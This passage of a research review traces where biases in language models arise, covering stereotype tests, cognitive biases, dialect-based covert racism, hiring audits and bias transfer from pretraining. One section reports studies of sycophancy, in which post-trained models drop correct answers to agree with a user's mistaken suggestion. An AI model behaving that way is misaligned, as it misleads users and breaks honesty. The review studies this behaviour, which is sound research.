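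The LPD also includes preferences that may have nothing to do with the group. In the three base models, adding noise to the group word removed 40% to 85% of the preference. Some of the rest may exist because a model assigns "lazy" a higher probability than "diligent" whoever the sentence is about. For professions in OLMo, the LPD rose by 0.028 (14.1%) after post-training, but the part that noise could remove rose by only 0.004. Most of the increase may therefore reflect a change in the model's general preference for certain words.

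Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires intervention during pretraining. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they compared released models and did not test post-training aimed at these stereotypes. The models they traced had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The test also measured the probability of prewritten sentences rather than anything the models wrote, so an assistant could keep such a preference and seldom express it in an answer.

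### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak and colleagues tried to trace the 32 cognitive biases to either pretraining or fine-tuning by swapping the fine-tuning data between models, a method they call cross-tuning. They used two pretrained models, OLMo 7B and Google's T5 11B, and the instruction datasets the developers had originally used to fine-tune them. OLMo's dataset, Tulu 2, consists of conversations between users and assistants, while T5's, Flan, combines more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers fine-tuned each model on each dataset with three random seeds, producing 12 models.

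They then measured each model's biases. In a test of anchoring, for example, the model plays a manager who must decide what share of testing equipment to allocate to a new protocol. The loaded version begins with an extra question about whether the share will be more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1. A score near zero means that the added wording made no systematic difference, a positive score means that it shifted the answer as it would for a typical person, and a negative score means that it shifted the answer the opposite way.

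Each model's 32 scores form a profile, and the distance between two profiles shows how different the models are. Itzhak and colleagues grouped the profiles by pretrained model and then by instruction dataset, and checked which grouping fitted better. One of their measures is the silhouette score. For a single model it is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

where $a$ is its average distance from the other members of its own group and $b$ its average distance from the other group. The score is close to 1 if the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 if they overlap.

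The researchers also made longer profiles from 6,000 scores for individual scenarios, and repeated that analysis on six models that other developers had made from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The average silhouette scores were:

| Grouping | 32 biases | 6,000 scenarios | Llama 2 and Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| By instruction dataset | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
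| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

The pretrained model predicted the profile better than the instruction dataset did every time. But even 0.104 is a low score, and the groups overlap heavily. On the 32 biases, models built from different pretrained models were on average only 12% further apart than models built from the same one. The difference was 4% when models were grouped by instruction dataset instead.

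The design also can't show which properties of the pretrained model mattered. OLMo and T5 differ in size, architecture and pretraining text. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining the same model on different corpora but ruled it out as too expensive. Comparing Llama 2 with Mistral helps a little, since both have about 7 billion parameters.

Chance had a large effect on some biases. Three copies of T5, fine-tuned on the same Flan data with different random seeds, scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for favouritism towards one's own group. On stereotyping, 11 of the 12 models scored too close to zero to count as biased in either direction. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about social stereotypes, although they were among the 32 biases tested.

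Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores to train the assistant. They usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces differences in values between reward models built on Llama and on Google's Gemma to the word probabilities of the pretrained models. The inherited biases appeared again when the researchers trained their own reward models on different base models, controlling for the source and quantity of the preference data. Preference training may therefore pass on biases from a second pretrained model, in addition to those already in the assistant.

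### Biases that show only after fine-tuning

Some of the biases Itzhak and colleagues studied were hard to find in the base models. One was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than by its logic. On logically valid arguments, OLMo scored 0.04 before fine-tuning and −0.32 afterwards, while T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. Someone who compared only these scores would attribute the changes to the instruction data.

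Swapping the datasets points to a different explanation. All six OLMo-based models had negative scores and all six T5-based models had positive ones, whichever dataset was used. Itzhak and colleagues attribute this to latent bias, a tendency a model acquires in pretraining but shows in its answers only after fine-tuning. The effect was weaker in their own T5 models, which averaged 0.10 with Flan and 0.08 with Tulu 2. The pattern was also less clear for the certainty effect, a preference for sure outcomes over uncertain ones of higher value. For that bias, the OLMo-based and T5-based groups each had both positive and negative scores.

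A base model may show no bias because it can't do the test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing yields 25%, the base versions of OLMo and T5 scored 28.6% and 23.0%. A model that answers almost at random will respond similarly to the neutral and loaded versions of a question, so its bias score will be near zero. Fine-tuning could then reveal a latent bias by teaching the model to answer questions. However, Itzhak and colleagues inferred this bias from the fine-tuned models' answers and did not observe it inside the base models. The two base models might instead have had no such bias, but pretraining might have disposed them to learn different things from the same instructions.

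### Sycophancy and other responses to cues

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, seems to come much more from post-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested base and post-trained models from five families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The study added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's mistaken suggestion, an irrelevant fact, worked examples with wrong answers, or a false record of the model's own earlier answer. A model "flipped" if it answered correctly without the cue but chose the wrong answer the cue pointed to when it was added.

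The base version of Llama 3.1 8B flipped on 11 questions and the post-trained version on about 5,950. In Gemma, Mistral and OLMo 2, the base model flipped 1.2% to 3.9% as often as the post-trained one. These counts probably exaggerate the difference, because a base model that knows fewer of the answers has fewer chances to flip. For OLMo 2, Gupta and colleagues also report the flip rate among questions that the model could answer without the cue. That rate still rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, the stage that trains the model on example answers.

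A base model might register a cue without acting on it. To check, the researchers recorded the base model's internal states on the same questions and used them to predict which questions the post-trained model would flip on. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped question is ranked above one on which the model kept its answer, where guessing gives 0.5. Because the model might flip more easily on harder questions, they repeated the test without the cues and subtracted that score from the first.

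The cues added only 0.01 to 0.09 to the AUROC in the four base models that rarely flipped. In the post-trained models, the researchers predicted flips with an AUROC 0.20 to 0.31 above chance. They describe this as a three- to fivefold amplification by alignment tuning, their term for post-training. The multiple is rough because they measured the base models' scores against a control for difficulty and the post-trained models' scores against random guessing. It also covers only the signal inside the models, and their behaviour changed by more than that.

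In the base models, an explicit suggestion from the user added 0.17 to the AUROC, compared with an average of 0.03 for five other cues. A model may therefore learn to detect suggestions during pretraining and to follow them during post-training. In the post-trained models, subtracting the internal direction associated with a cue corrected 7% to 20% of the flipped answers, while subtracting a random direction corrected fewer than 5%. The direction therefore plays some part in causing the flips.

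### Which biases come from which stage

Itzhak and colleagues name pretraining as the main source of cognitive biases, while Gupta and colleagues name alignment tuning as the main source of responses to cues. Both can be right, partly because their methods detect different effects. Itzhak and colleagues used cross-tuning, which compares fine-tuned models with one another and so misses any effect that both datasets have on every model. If Flan and Tulu 2 both made models more sensitive to hints, grouping the models by dataset would not reveal it. Gupta and colleagues could detect such a change because they compared each model before and after post-training. But they did not swap datasets between models, so they can't show how far the pretrained model determines which cues a post-trained model follows.

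The evidence best supports dividing biases by what later training rewards. Associations between social groups and jobs or traits come mainly from pretraining, and ordinary post-training changes them little because few instruction examples depend on whether a nurse is "she". Sycophancy and refusal depend much more on post-training. Almost every instruction example rewards a model for using what the user has written, so a model could easily learn to use the user's mistakes too. Many cognitive biases seem to need both stages, with fine-tuning bringing out a tendency whose direction depends partly on the pretrained model. A developer who tests only the base model may therefore find its stereotypes but miss sycophancy that appears after post-training.

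Qwen2.5 7B does not fit this division. Its base version flipped on about 5,580 questions, compared with 3,680 for its post-trained version. Gupta and colleagues point out that Alibaba used earlier instruction-tuned Qwen models to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it. They could not test whether this caused the difference, but if it did, a base model can pick up an assistant's habits before its own post-training.

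## How a model's outputs change after post-training

Post-training changes an assistant's answers a great deal, and users see those answers but not the model's internal states. For example, a test might describe two unemployed people, one Black and one White, and ask which of them didn't work hard enough to keep their job, without giving any evidence about either. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, answered 98% of such questions in a standard bias test by saying that the answer couldn't be determined. In less direct tests, the same model still paired groups with stereotypes.

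Researchers call a bias explicit or overt when it shows in a model's answers to direct questions about a group, and implicit or covert when only an indirect test reveals it. This distinction is separate from the one between intrinsic and extrinsic bias, which concerns where a bias is located (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025, *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*). For example, a job recommendation that is skewed by race but never mentions it is both extrinsic and covert.

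Stereotypes can also appear in friendly wording. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models still wrote stereotyped accounts of African Americans' upbringings, but in an extremely positive tone. A filter for hostile language would miss these accounts.

### The same message in two dialects

The best-known evidence of covert bias comes from an adaptation of the matched-guise technique, in which linguists play recordings in two dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, used written texts instead. One text begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart expresses the same thought in standard American English. The researchers inserted each text into prompts that did not mention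 race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and recorded the probability of adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy".

For an adjective $x$ and $n$ pairs of texts, the association score is

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x \mid a_i)}{P(x \mid s_i)},$$

where $a_i$ is the prompt with the African American English text and $s_i$ the prompt with its standard English version. If "lazy" is twice as likely after the first as after the second, that pair contributes $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A positive score means that the model links the adjective more with African American English. Hofmann and colleagues had 2,019 matched pairs, and they also compared unmatched tweets in the two dialects, since real applicants don't write the same things.

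"AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect" reports tests of 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". All three were also among the five that Americans most often chose for African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951. When the prompts named the racial group instead of using the dialect, the adjectives were much more favourable. The contrast was sharpest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two models trained on human feedback. Their leading adjectives were all positive when the prompts named the group, but all negative when the prompts used the dialect.

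In tests of decision-making, the models linked African American English least with jobs such as professor and economist, and most with jobs such as cook and guard. In invented trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. For defendants who had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. No court decides cases this way, so the rates themselves mean little, but nothing in the texts justified a difference between the dialects. Further tests with Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

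Hofmann and colleagues tested the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which was trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. They scored the leading adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The overt score rose from 0.22 to 1.05, while the covert score went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be due to chance. The gap between overt and covert bias therefore grew because the overt associations improved. The covert stereotypes became slightly stronger, but not significantly, so the comparison doesn't show that human feedback makes covert prejudice worse. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the usual feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects alike. That fits the way fine-tuning works, since it doesn't change behavior unrelated to its examples.

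GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may differ in more than feedback, however. *Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of this training by computing the association scores for the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B before and after training them on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. In Llama 3, the covert scores for personality traits rose by 0.175 on average, with a standard deviation across traits of only 0.031. Nearly every trait moved by about the same amount, so their order hardly changed. The overt scores fell by 0.365 with a standard deviation of 0.232, so the traits moved by very different amounts, although the overt measurement is noisier because few words name a racial group. Training on preference data translated into African American English did not remove the covert pattern either.

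Before preference training, Llama 3 covertly associated African American English with both very unfavourable and very favourable traits, and standard English with neutral ones. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary preference training leaves dialect associations in place, but those associations vary from one base model to another.

### Retests on newer models

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations between January and March 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 35 short texts, each written in African American English and in another dialect with the same content. When asked whether the writer was hireable, every model answered "yes" less often for the African American English versions, by an average of 31 percentage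 points. When asked whether the writer was intelligent, 16 of the 19 models did so, and the average gap across all the models was 18 points.

The largest gap, 77 points, was for professional tone. Törnberg argues that no linguistic fact justifies it, because African American English follows rules as consistently as any other variety. But ratings of tone may partly reflect employers' conventional expectations, and the study had no human raters for comparison. The gaps for intelligence and hireability are clearer evidence of a judgement about the person.

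*Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test, in which models chose whether the writer of a sentence was a software engineer or a janitor. The test used 15 sentences, each in an African American English and a standard English version. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 chose janitor for 14 of the 15 sentences in African American English and 8 of the 15 in standard English. Llama 3.2 and Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini showed little or no difference on this question. Some pairs differ by only a letter or two, such as "what's coming next" and "what's comin next", so 15 sentences can show that the effect still occurs but not how common it is.

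The format of the question also affects how much bias a model shows. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three post-trained models rate the 2,019 matched tweets for 12 traits on a scale from 1 to 5. They measured the gap between paired ratings with Cohen's $d$, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. When each tweet appeared alone, the gap for articulateness was between 0.59 and 0.69 in all three models, a medium-sized effect in favour of standard English. The gap for determination was below 0.2, which is negligible.

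When the models received both versions of a tweet together, most gaps grew. In DeepSeek-V3, $d$ rose by 52% on average. Side-by-side effects were smaller in other versions of Llama than in the main one, Llama 3.1 8B. Ranking job applicants is closer to the side-by-side format than to separate ratings, so tests that present one text at a time may understate the bias in such uses.

Kondapally and colleagues also told the models which dialect each tweet was in. In the side-by-side format, this label widened the gaps in DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's small GPT-4 model, although it should have narrowed them if post-training reliably suppressed bias whenever a prompt made race apparent. They present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' findings, but the two tests differ. Hofmann and colleagues' overt prompts named a racial group and contained no dialect, while Kondapally and colleagues' prompts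 included text in the dialect and named the dialect. A model can give favourable answers about African Americans in general and still rate a particular text in the dialect unfavourably.

### Word pairs and paired candidates

Bai and colleagues wanted tests that need only a model's answers, because companies rarely reveal their models' internal states or word probabilities. They tested eight post-trained models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3, three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, and Alpaca, a small model based on Llama. The tests covered 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health (including age, weight and disability).

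Their word-association test gives the model a list of words and asks it to write one of two group labels next to each. In one run, GPT-4 had to put "girl" or "boy" next to 14 school subjects. It used each label seven times, giving "girl" five arts subjects and two sciences, and "boy" five sciences and two arts subjects. The bias score adds the share of each group's words that fit the stereotype and subtracts 1:

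$$\frac{5}{7} + \frac{5}{7} - 1 \approx 0.43.$$

A score of 0 means no leaning, and 1 means that every word followed the stereotype. In the run that Bai and colleagues describe, GPT-4 scored 1 because it assigned all eight pleasant words to the label "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black". Across the eight models, 19 of the 21 stereotypes appeared.

Race produced the strongest associations, but the words "black" and "white" also name colours, and in English blackness often stands for gloom or evil. The biases were smaller when the test used African or Arab names, and there were none with Asian or Hispanic names. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) examined this ambiguity by comparing the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B. The post-trained model agreed with 8.1% of openly racist statements, compared with 49.6% for the base model, but it paired "black"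 with negative words, guilt or weapons 91.4% of the time, up from 64.1%.

Sun and colleagues conclude that post-training increases implicit bias by making the model less likely to treat the words as racial, so its safeguards don't take effect. When they replaced the internal states for "black" and "white" in the smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct with states from a prompt explicitly about race, the share of biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The post-trained model may instead have been mostly answering a question about colours. In the 70B model, using racially typical names such as DeShawn and Jake lowered the figure to 38.5%, below the 50% that would indicate no bias. The rise to 91.4% is therefore weak evidence of growing prejudice against Black people.

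The relative-decision test, also by Bai and colleagues, is closer to real use. The model writes short profiles of two people and then decides which of them should get which role. For example, when GPT-4 profiled a young married couple, Julia and Ben, who were to lead workshops on weddings and management, it tended to give Julia the weddings workshop and Ben the management one. It also tended to recommend Black candidates for secretarial posts and White candidates for executive ones. Decisions were less biased than word associations overall, but again 19 of the 21 stereotypes appeared. The models refused about 20% of the decision prompts and none of the word lists. They also showed some bias in the other direction, favouring gay candidates over straight ones.

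Bai and colleagues linked the two tests by having GPT-4 do both in a single prompt. Each one-unit increase in the association score, such as from no leaning to a complete one, multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. The link is probably stronger than it would be in practice, because the decisions used the same stereotypes as the word lists and the model's answer to the first task could influence its answer to the second. The researchers acknowledge that matching the decisions so closely to the word lists limits how well the test represents real decisions.

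GPT-4 was also less biased when it assessed one person at a time. It usually answered yes when asked whether a female student should study science. But a model that rates a boy and a girl as both suitable for science can still pick the boy every time it has to choose between them, because even a slight bias is enough to decide the choice.

### From mostly men to mostly women

In the tests of dialect and word association, post-training leaves covert bias much as it was. Stories about workers change far more. Thaler and colleagues, who found that the base version of OLMo 7B wrote about men even more often than its training corpus did, also tested two later versions. The first had supervised fine-tuning on instructions, and the second had preference training as well. This table shows how far the gender split of the texts was from even, on their scale from 0 to 0.5:

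| Occupations | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and engineering | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Construction and extraction | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Healthcare support | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The score ignores direction, so it does not show the shift toward women. After supervised fine-tuning, engineers were almost evenly split. After preference training, women outnumbered men in most occupations, with some of the largest increases in the sciences and engineering, though manual jobs still had comparatively few women. Healthcare support went from nearly even in the base model to very unequal. The correlation with the pretraining corpus weakened to moderate or low, so tuning had changed the order of the occupations somewhat as well as the overall level.

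In the supervised examples, 61% of the gendered terms that occurred with occupations were male. In the preference data, both the accepted and the rejected answers contained more male terms than female, but the average imbalance was larger in the rejected answers (20.4%, against 12.8%). Thaler and colleagues suggest that this difference shifted the model towards female terms. It could explain how the model came to use more female terms than male, even though neither set of answers did. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the proportions in its text, whereas preference training rewards it for favouring accepted answers over rejected ones, which can move its outputs beyond the proportions in either.

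*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* examined four checkpoints of the newer OLMo 3 7B: the base model, supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The researchers collected 19,200 stories about workers in 15 occupations. Half the prompts stated the worker's gender, and the other half left the model to assume one. A second language model labelled each worker's gender, and its labels were correct for 90.5% of the stories with a stated gender.

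When the prompt gave no gender, the odds of a female worker were 2.31 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. The first increase is the best established. The later ones could be partly chance, because the 95% confidence intervals for the three stages overlap heavily. Some of the first increase may come from a change in the prompt, since the base model was given the opening of a story to continue, while the later checkpoints were instructed to write one. Thaler and colleagues had to make a similar change.

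The supervised data don't explain the shift. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, equivalent to odds of about 1.08, far below 2.31, and most mentions of the 15 occupations in those data referred to men. The study does not identify the cause. Unlike the older OLMo, this base model already overrepresented women relative to US labour statistics in nearly all of the 84 occupations the researchers checked, so post-training widened an existing skew.

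When prompts stated the worker's gender, the researchers also measured how much the stories written from the same prompt varied in content. In the base model, stories about women varied slightly more than stories about men. Post-training reversed this difference by making the stories about men much more varied while adding little or no variety to those about women. A count of female characters would miss this, because a model can write about more women while giving them less varied lives than men.

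### How an average can move while the order stays

Researchers call a shift past the intended balance overcorrection. The OLMo 3 figures make it possible to work through an example. With post-training stage and other factors held constant, the odds of a female worker were 7.40 times as high for nurses as for artists, 0.23 times as high for engineers and 0.006 times as high for carpenters. Suppose the base model makes half of its artists women, and post-training multiplies the odds by 3.14 in every occupation. The shares of women would then be:

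| Occupation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 88% | 96% |
| Artist | 50% | 76% |
| Engineer | 19% | 42% |
| Carpenter | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The average rises by more than 14 percentage points, but nursing is still the most female job and carpentry the least. In logarithms, the change adds the same constant $c$ to each occupation's log-odds $\ell$, so it cancels from any comparison between two of them:

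$$(\ell_{\text{nurse}} + c) - (\ell_{\text{carpenter}} + c) = \ell_{\text{nurse}} - \ell_{\text{carpenter}}.$$

The example assumes an equal effect in every occupation, as the study's regression did, so the regression can't show that the order persisted. The separate results for each occupation are better evidence. In those results, the male-dominated occupations were the least likely to have female workers at every stage.

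Whether a model has overcorrected depends on what counts as balance. Thaler and colleagues measured the distance from an even split, while the OLMo 3 study compared the stories with the actual workforce. A model that made half its carpenters women would match an even split but greatly overstate the share of women among actual carpenters. The OLMo 3 researchers say they use the workforce figures as a reference point, not a target.

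### Hiring tests that disagree

Overcorrection helps explain why some recent audits find that models favour women and minority applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models with a correspondence audit, in which an employer receives paired applications that suggest different races or genders. Each model received more than 24,000 pairs. GPT-3.5 favoured White applicants by 2.12 percentage points and men by 1.92. Every model from 2024 or later either treated Black and White applicants alike or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points. Those models also favoured women or showed no gender gap. OpenAI's models went from favouring White applicants by 2.12 points in 2023 to favouring Black applicants by 0.61 in 2024, and showed no significant racial gap in 2026.

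Törnberg found both these results and the seemingly contradictory dialect results in the same 19 models. Every model rated applicants with Black names as more hireable than those with White names, by 3 percentage points on average, and those with Arab names by nearly 8. But every model rated writers of African American English as less hireable. Even with names as the cue, most of the models rated Black people as less self-disciplined (by 6 points on average) and less warm (by 2). Most of the name effects were small, and only 116 of 2,964 comparisons were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

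Törnberg proposes that developers have corrected the bias people check most often, which would explain why favouritism appears for names and hiring but not for other cues and traits. Anyone can change "Emily" to "Lakisha" on a CV and compare the scores, but few people would think of rewriting a cover letter in another dialect. The study did not test base models or examine training data, so this explanation remains an inference. An employer who checked only names could conclude that a system was fair, or even favoured minorities, while it marked down applicants for how they write.

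Whether a model favours women or men can also depend on the outcome measured. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man with the same CV, and they rated her as more qualified. But they recommended paying her less, in some models about 89 cents for every dollar they recommended for the man.

A model can also penalize some applicants even when it shows little bias on average. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash score invented freelancers for invented projects. It found little or no average discrimination against women or people with Arabic-sounding names. But the model lowered minority candidates' scores more than others' for a weak reputation or for having only some of the required skills. A test that gives every applicant a strong CV would not detect this difference.

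These results still conflict with those of Bai and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 recommended White candidates for executive posts and Black candidates for secretarial ones. They tested an older model, which may explain part of the difference. Their task also differed, because GPT-4 had to assign two jobs of unequal status and could not recommend both candidates for the better one. In a correspondence audit, the model judges whether each applicant deserves a callback, so it can pass by approving everyone. Both designs are valid, but an employer who wants to know how a system will behave needs a test with the same choices, cues and outcomes as the task the system will actually perform.

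### Why probability tests show smaller changes

The odds tripled in OLMo 3's stories, whereas in the causal-tracing study by Yahia and colleagues, post-training changed the preference for stereotyped sentences by between −9% and +14%. The results differ partly because the tests measure different things. The stories specify an occupation and leave the gender open, while the StereoSet sentences specify a group and compare two traits. A model could write about far more female engineers without changing the probabilities it assigns to traits in sentences about women. Even a test that compared pronouns would show little change if it averaged over occupations stereotyped as female and as male, because a general shift towards "she" strengthens the stereotype for nurses and weakens it for carpenters.

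The way programs choose words can also magnify small changes in probability. They usually adjust the model's probabilities with a setting called temperature, then choose each word at random in proportion to the results. A temperature of $\tau$ raises the odds between two words to the power $1/\tau$. If post-training changes the split between a female and a male first name from 50–50 to 60–40, a user at temperature 1 sees the female name 60% of the time. At 0.2, the lowest setting in the OLMo 3 study, the odds are $1.5^5$, or about 7.6 to 1, and the user sees it 88% of the time. The name usually determines the gender used throughout the story, and therefore how the study counts it.

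Post-training also mainly teaches a model how to respond to instructions. The stories, unlike the StereoSet sentences, were responses to instructions, so they gave the new behaviour more opportunity to appear. The OLMo 3 model was also larger, with 7 billion parameters compared with 1 to 1.5 billion in the models that Yahia and colleagues traced. Nobody in these studies ran both tests on the same checkpoints, which would show how much of the difference comes from the tests and how much from the models. The Allen Institute has published all four OLMo 3 checkpoints, so the experiment is feasible.

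## Whether pretrained biases reach the task a model is used for

A stereotype in a pretrained model harms people on a task only if it changes what the model does on that task. For several years, the main evidence suggested that pretrained biases had little effect on later tasks. In 2022, Steed and colleagues altered a pretrained model in several ways, fine-tuned each version for the same tasks, and found that the biases of the finished classifiers hardly changed. This result applies less directly today, because it concerns fine-tuned classifiers about the size of BERT, and most people now prompt much larger models. Researchers still cite it as evidence that pretrained biases don't transfer, but its details support that conclusion less fully than its headline finding does.

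### Altering the model before fine-tuning

The experiment used RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter successor to BERT, on two tasks. In the first, the classifier matched each of more than 400,000 online biographies, without pronouns, to one of 28 occupations. In the second, it classified comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages as toxic or not, using just under 130,000 comments that people had labelled.

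For each occupation $y$, the measure of bias on the task was the true-positive-rate ratio,

$$\text{TPR ratio}_y=\frac{P(\hat Y=y\mid \text{she},\,Y=y)}{P(\hat Y=y\mid \text{he},\,Y=y)},$$

where $Y$ is the real occupation, $\hat Y$ is the classifier's answer, and "she" and "he" are the deleted pronouns. If the classifier recognises 60% of the surgeons with "she" and 80% of those with "he", the ratio is 0.75.

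The measure of bias in the pretrained model was the pronoun-ranking score,

$$\text{PRB}_y=\log\frac{p_{y,\text{she}}}{\pi_{y,\text{she}}}-\log\frac{p_{y,\text{he}}}{\pi_{y,\text{he}}}.$$

Here $p$ is the pronoun's probability with the occupation in the sentence, and $\pi$ is its probability with the occupation hidden. If the word "nurse" makes "she" three times as likely and "he" half as likely, the score is $\log 3-\log 0.5$, or about 1.8. A positive score means the model links the occupation with women.

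For the toxicity task, Steed and colleagues looked at 50 terms for groups of people, such as "gay" and "Muslim". For each term, they compared how often the classifier wrongly flagged harmless comments that mentioned it with how often it wrongly flagged harmless comments overall. To measure bias in the pretrained model, they had RoBERTa complete short sentences about each group and scored how negative the completions were.

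They then altered the model before fine-tuning. In some runs they replaced all its weights with random numbers, so the classifier started with no pretraining. In others they added random noise to its word vectors, or applied a debiasing method that subtracts an estimated bias component from its representations.

These changes to the pretrained model had little effect on the occupation classifier's biases. When the model started from random weights instead of pretrained ones, its pronoun-ranking scores were unrelated to the original scores. After fine-tuning, though, its biases across the 28 occupations correlated at 0.93 with those of the ordinary classifier. Debiasing at 50 times the standard strength gave a correlation of 0.96. At every debiasing strength, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon described with "he" as one described with "she".

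The toxicity classifier changed somewhat more. Its median bias fell modestly when the researchers added noise or skipped pretraining, but the largest biases, such as the one against the word "gay", did not shrink and sometimes grew.

To compare the influence of the pretrained model with that of the task data, Steed and colleagues fitted a regression across the different versions of the occupation classifier:

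$$\log(\text{TPR ratio}_y)=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{PRB}_y+\beta_2\,s_y+\dots$$

In this equation $s_y$ is the share of an occupation's biographies that used "she", and the dots stand for controls for the model version and the wording of the test sentences. The estimate of $\beta_2$ was 0.633, so a rise of ten percentage points in that share goes with a 6.5% rise in the ratio, since $e^{0.0633}\approx 1.065$. For surgeons that would mean a move from 0.77 to about 0.82. The estimate of $\beta_1$ was only −0.018. Lowering the pronoun-ranking score by 0.3, as debiasing did for nurses, went with a 0.5% rise in the ratio, whereas the bias transfer hypothesis predicts a fall.

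Without such controls, the pretrained bias and the task bias correlated at 0.43 across occupations. The regression suggests that they correlated because RoBERTa's pretraining text and the biographies contain the same stereotypes.

The toxicity results support that conclusion less strongly. False positives rose 3.7% with a one-standard-deviation increase in the negativity of RoBERTa's completions, and 6.3% with a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of a group's mentions that were toxic. Steed and colleagues infer that the task data matter more here as well. But in the unmodified model, the coefficient on negativity was 0.57 both before and after they controlled for the share of toxic mentions. So although the task data independently predict much of the bias, they don't account for its link with the pretrained model.

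### Two sources of the same bias

If the task data were the only cause of the bias, balancing them should remove it. Steed and colleagues discarded biographies at random until each occupation had as many with "she" as with "he". This made almost no difference, and the biases after balancing correlated at 0.94 with those before. They point out that balancing the numbers doesn't change the sentences themselves. For example, if women's biographies describe surgical careers in different words from men's, a classifier can still learn that difference from a balanced set.

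In the toxicity task, they went further and removed every comment that mentioned one of the 50 terms. They did this with and without pretraining, which makes it possible to separate the two sources. The table shows how closely each classifier's biases correlate with those of the ordinary one.

| | Comments left in | Comments removed |
|---|---|---|
| With pretraining | 1 (the ordinary classifier) | 0.93 |
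| Without pretraining | 0.64 | 0.09 |

Removing either source leaves much of the pattern in place, and it disappears only when both are gone, so an experimenter who removes one at a time may wrongly conclude that neither matters much. The 0.93 is also direct evidence of transfer, because this classifier's fine-tuning data had no comments about gay people or Muslims from which it could learn a prejudice against them. Steed and colleagues suspect that it relied on how words for these groups appear in the pretraining text. Their ordinary classifier marks the word "gay" as toxic even when it appears alone.

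The numbers come from one task. The classifier without pretraining was only 67.4% accurate, compared with 94.3% for the pretrained one, so some of the fall to 0.64 may be noise. A few mentions of a term were also enough to give a network without pretraining the same biases as a pretrained one, so the task data alone could certainly cause them.

*Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) describes a similar difficulty with links between single words and particular answers. The researchers reweighted the training examples to weaken these links. On two datasets of sentence pairs, the fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa-large still showed very strong evidence of them. Simpler networks trained from scratch did too, so pretraining can't be the only reason the links survive reweighting.

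### When the task data do not mention the bias

The biographies used to fine-tune RoBERTa contained the same stereotype it had already learned in pretraining. A more revealing test of inheritance uses fine-tuning data without the bias, so that any bias in the finished model must come from pretraining. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) ran such tests on image classifiers in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*

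They start from a simple case that shows why a bias might persist. A linear classifier multiplies an input $x$ by a list of weights $w$, and a function $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. Training on an example $x_i$ with the label $y_i$ changes the weights in proportion to

$$(\sigma(w\cdot x_i)-y_i)\,x_i,$$

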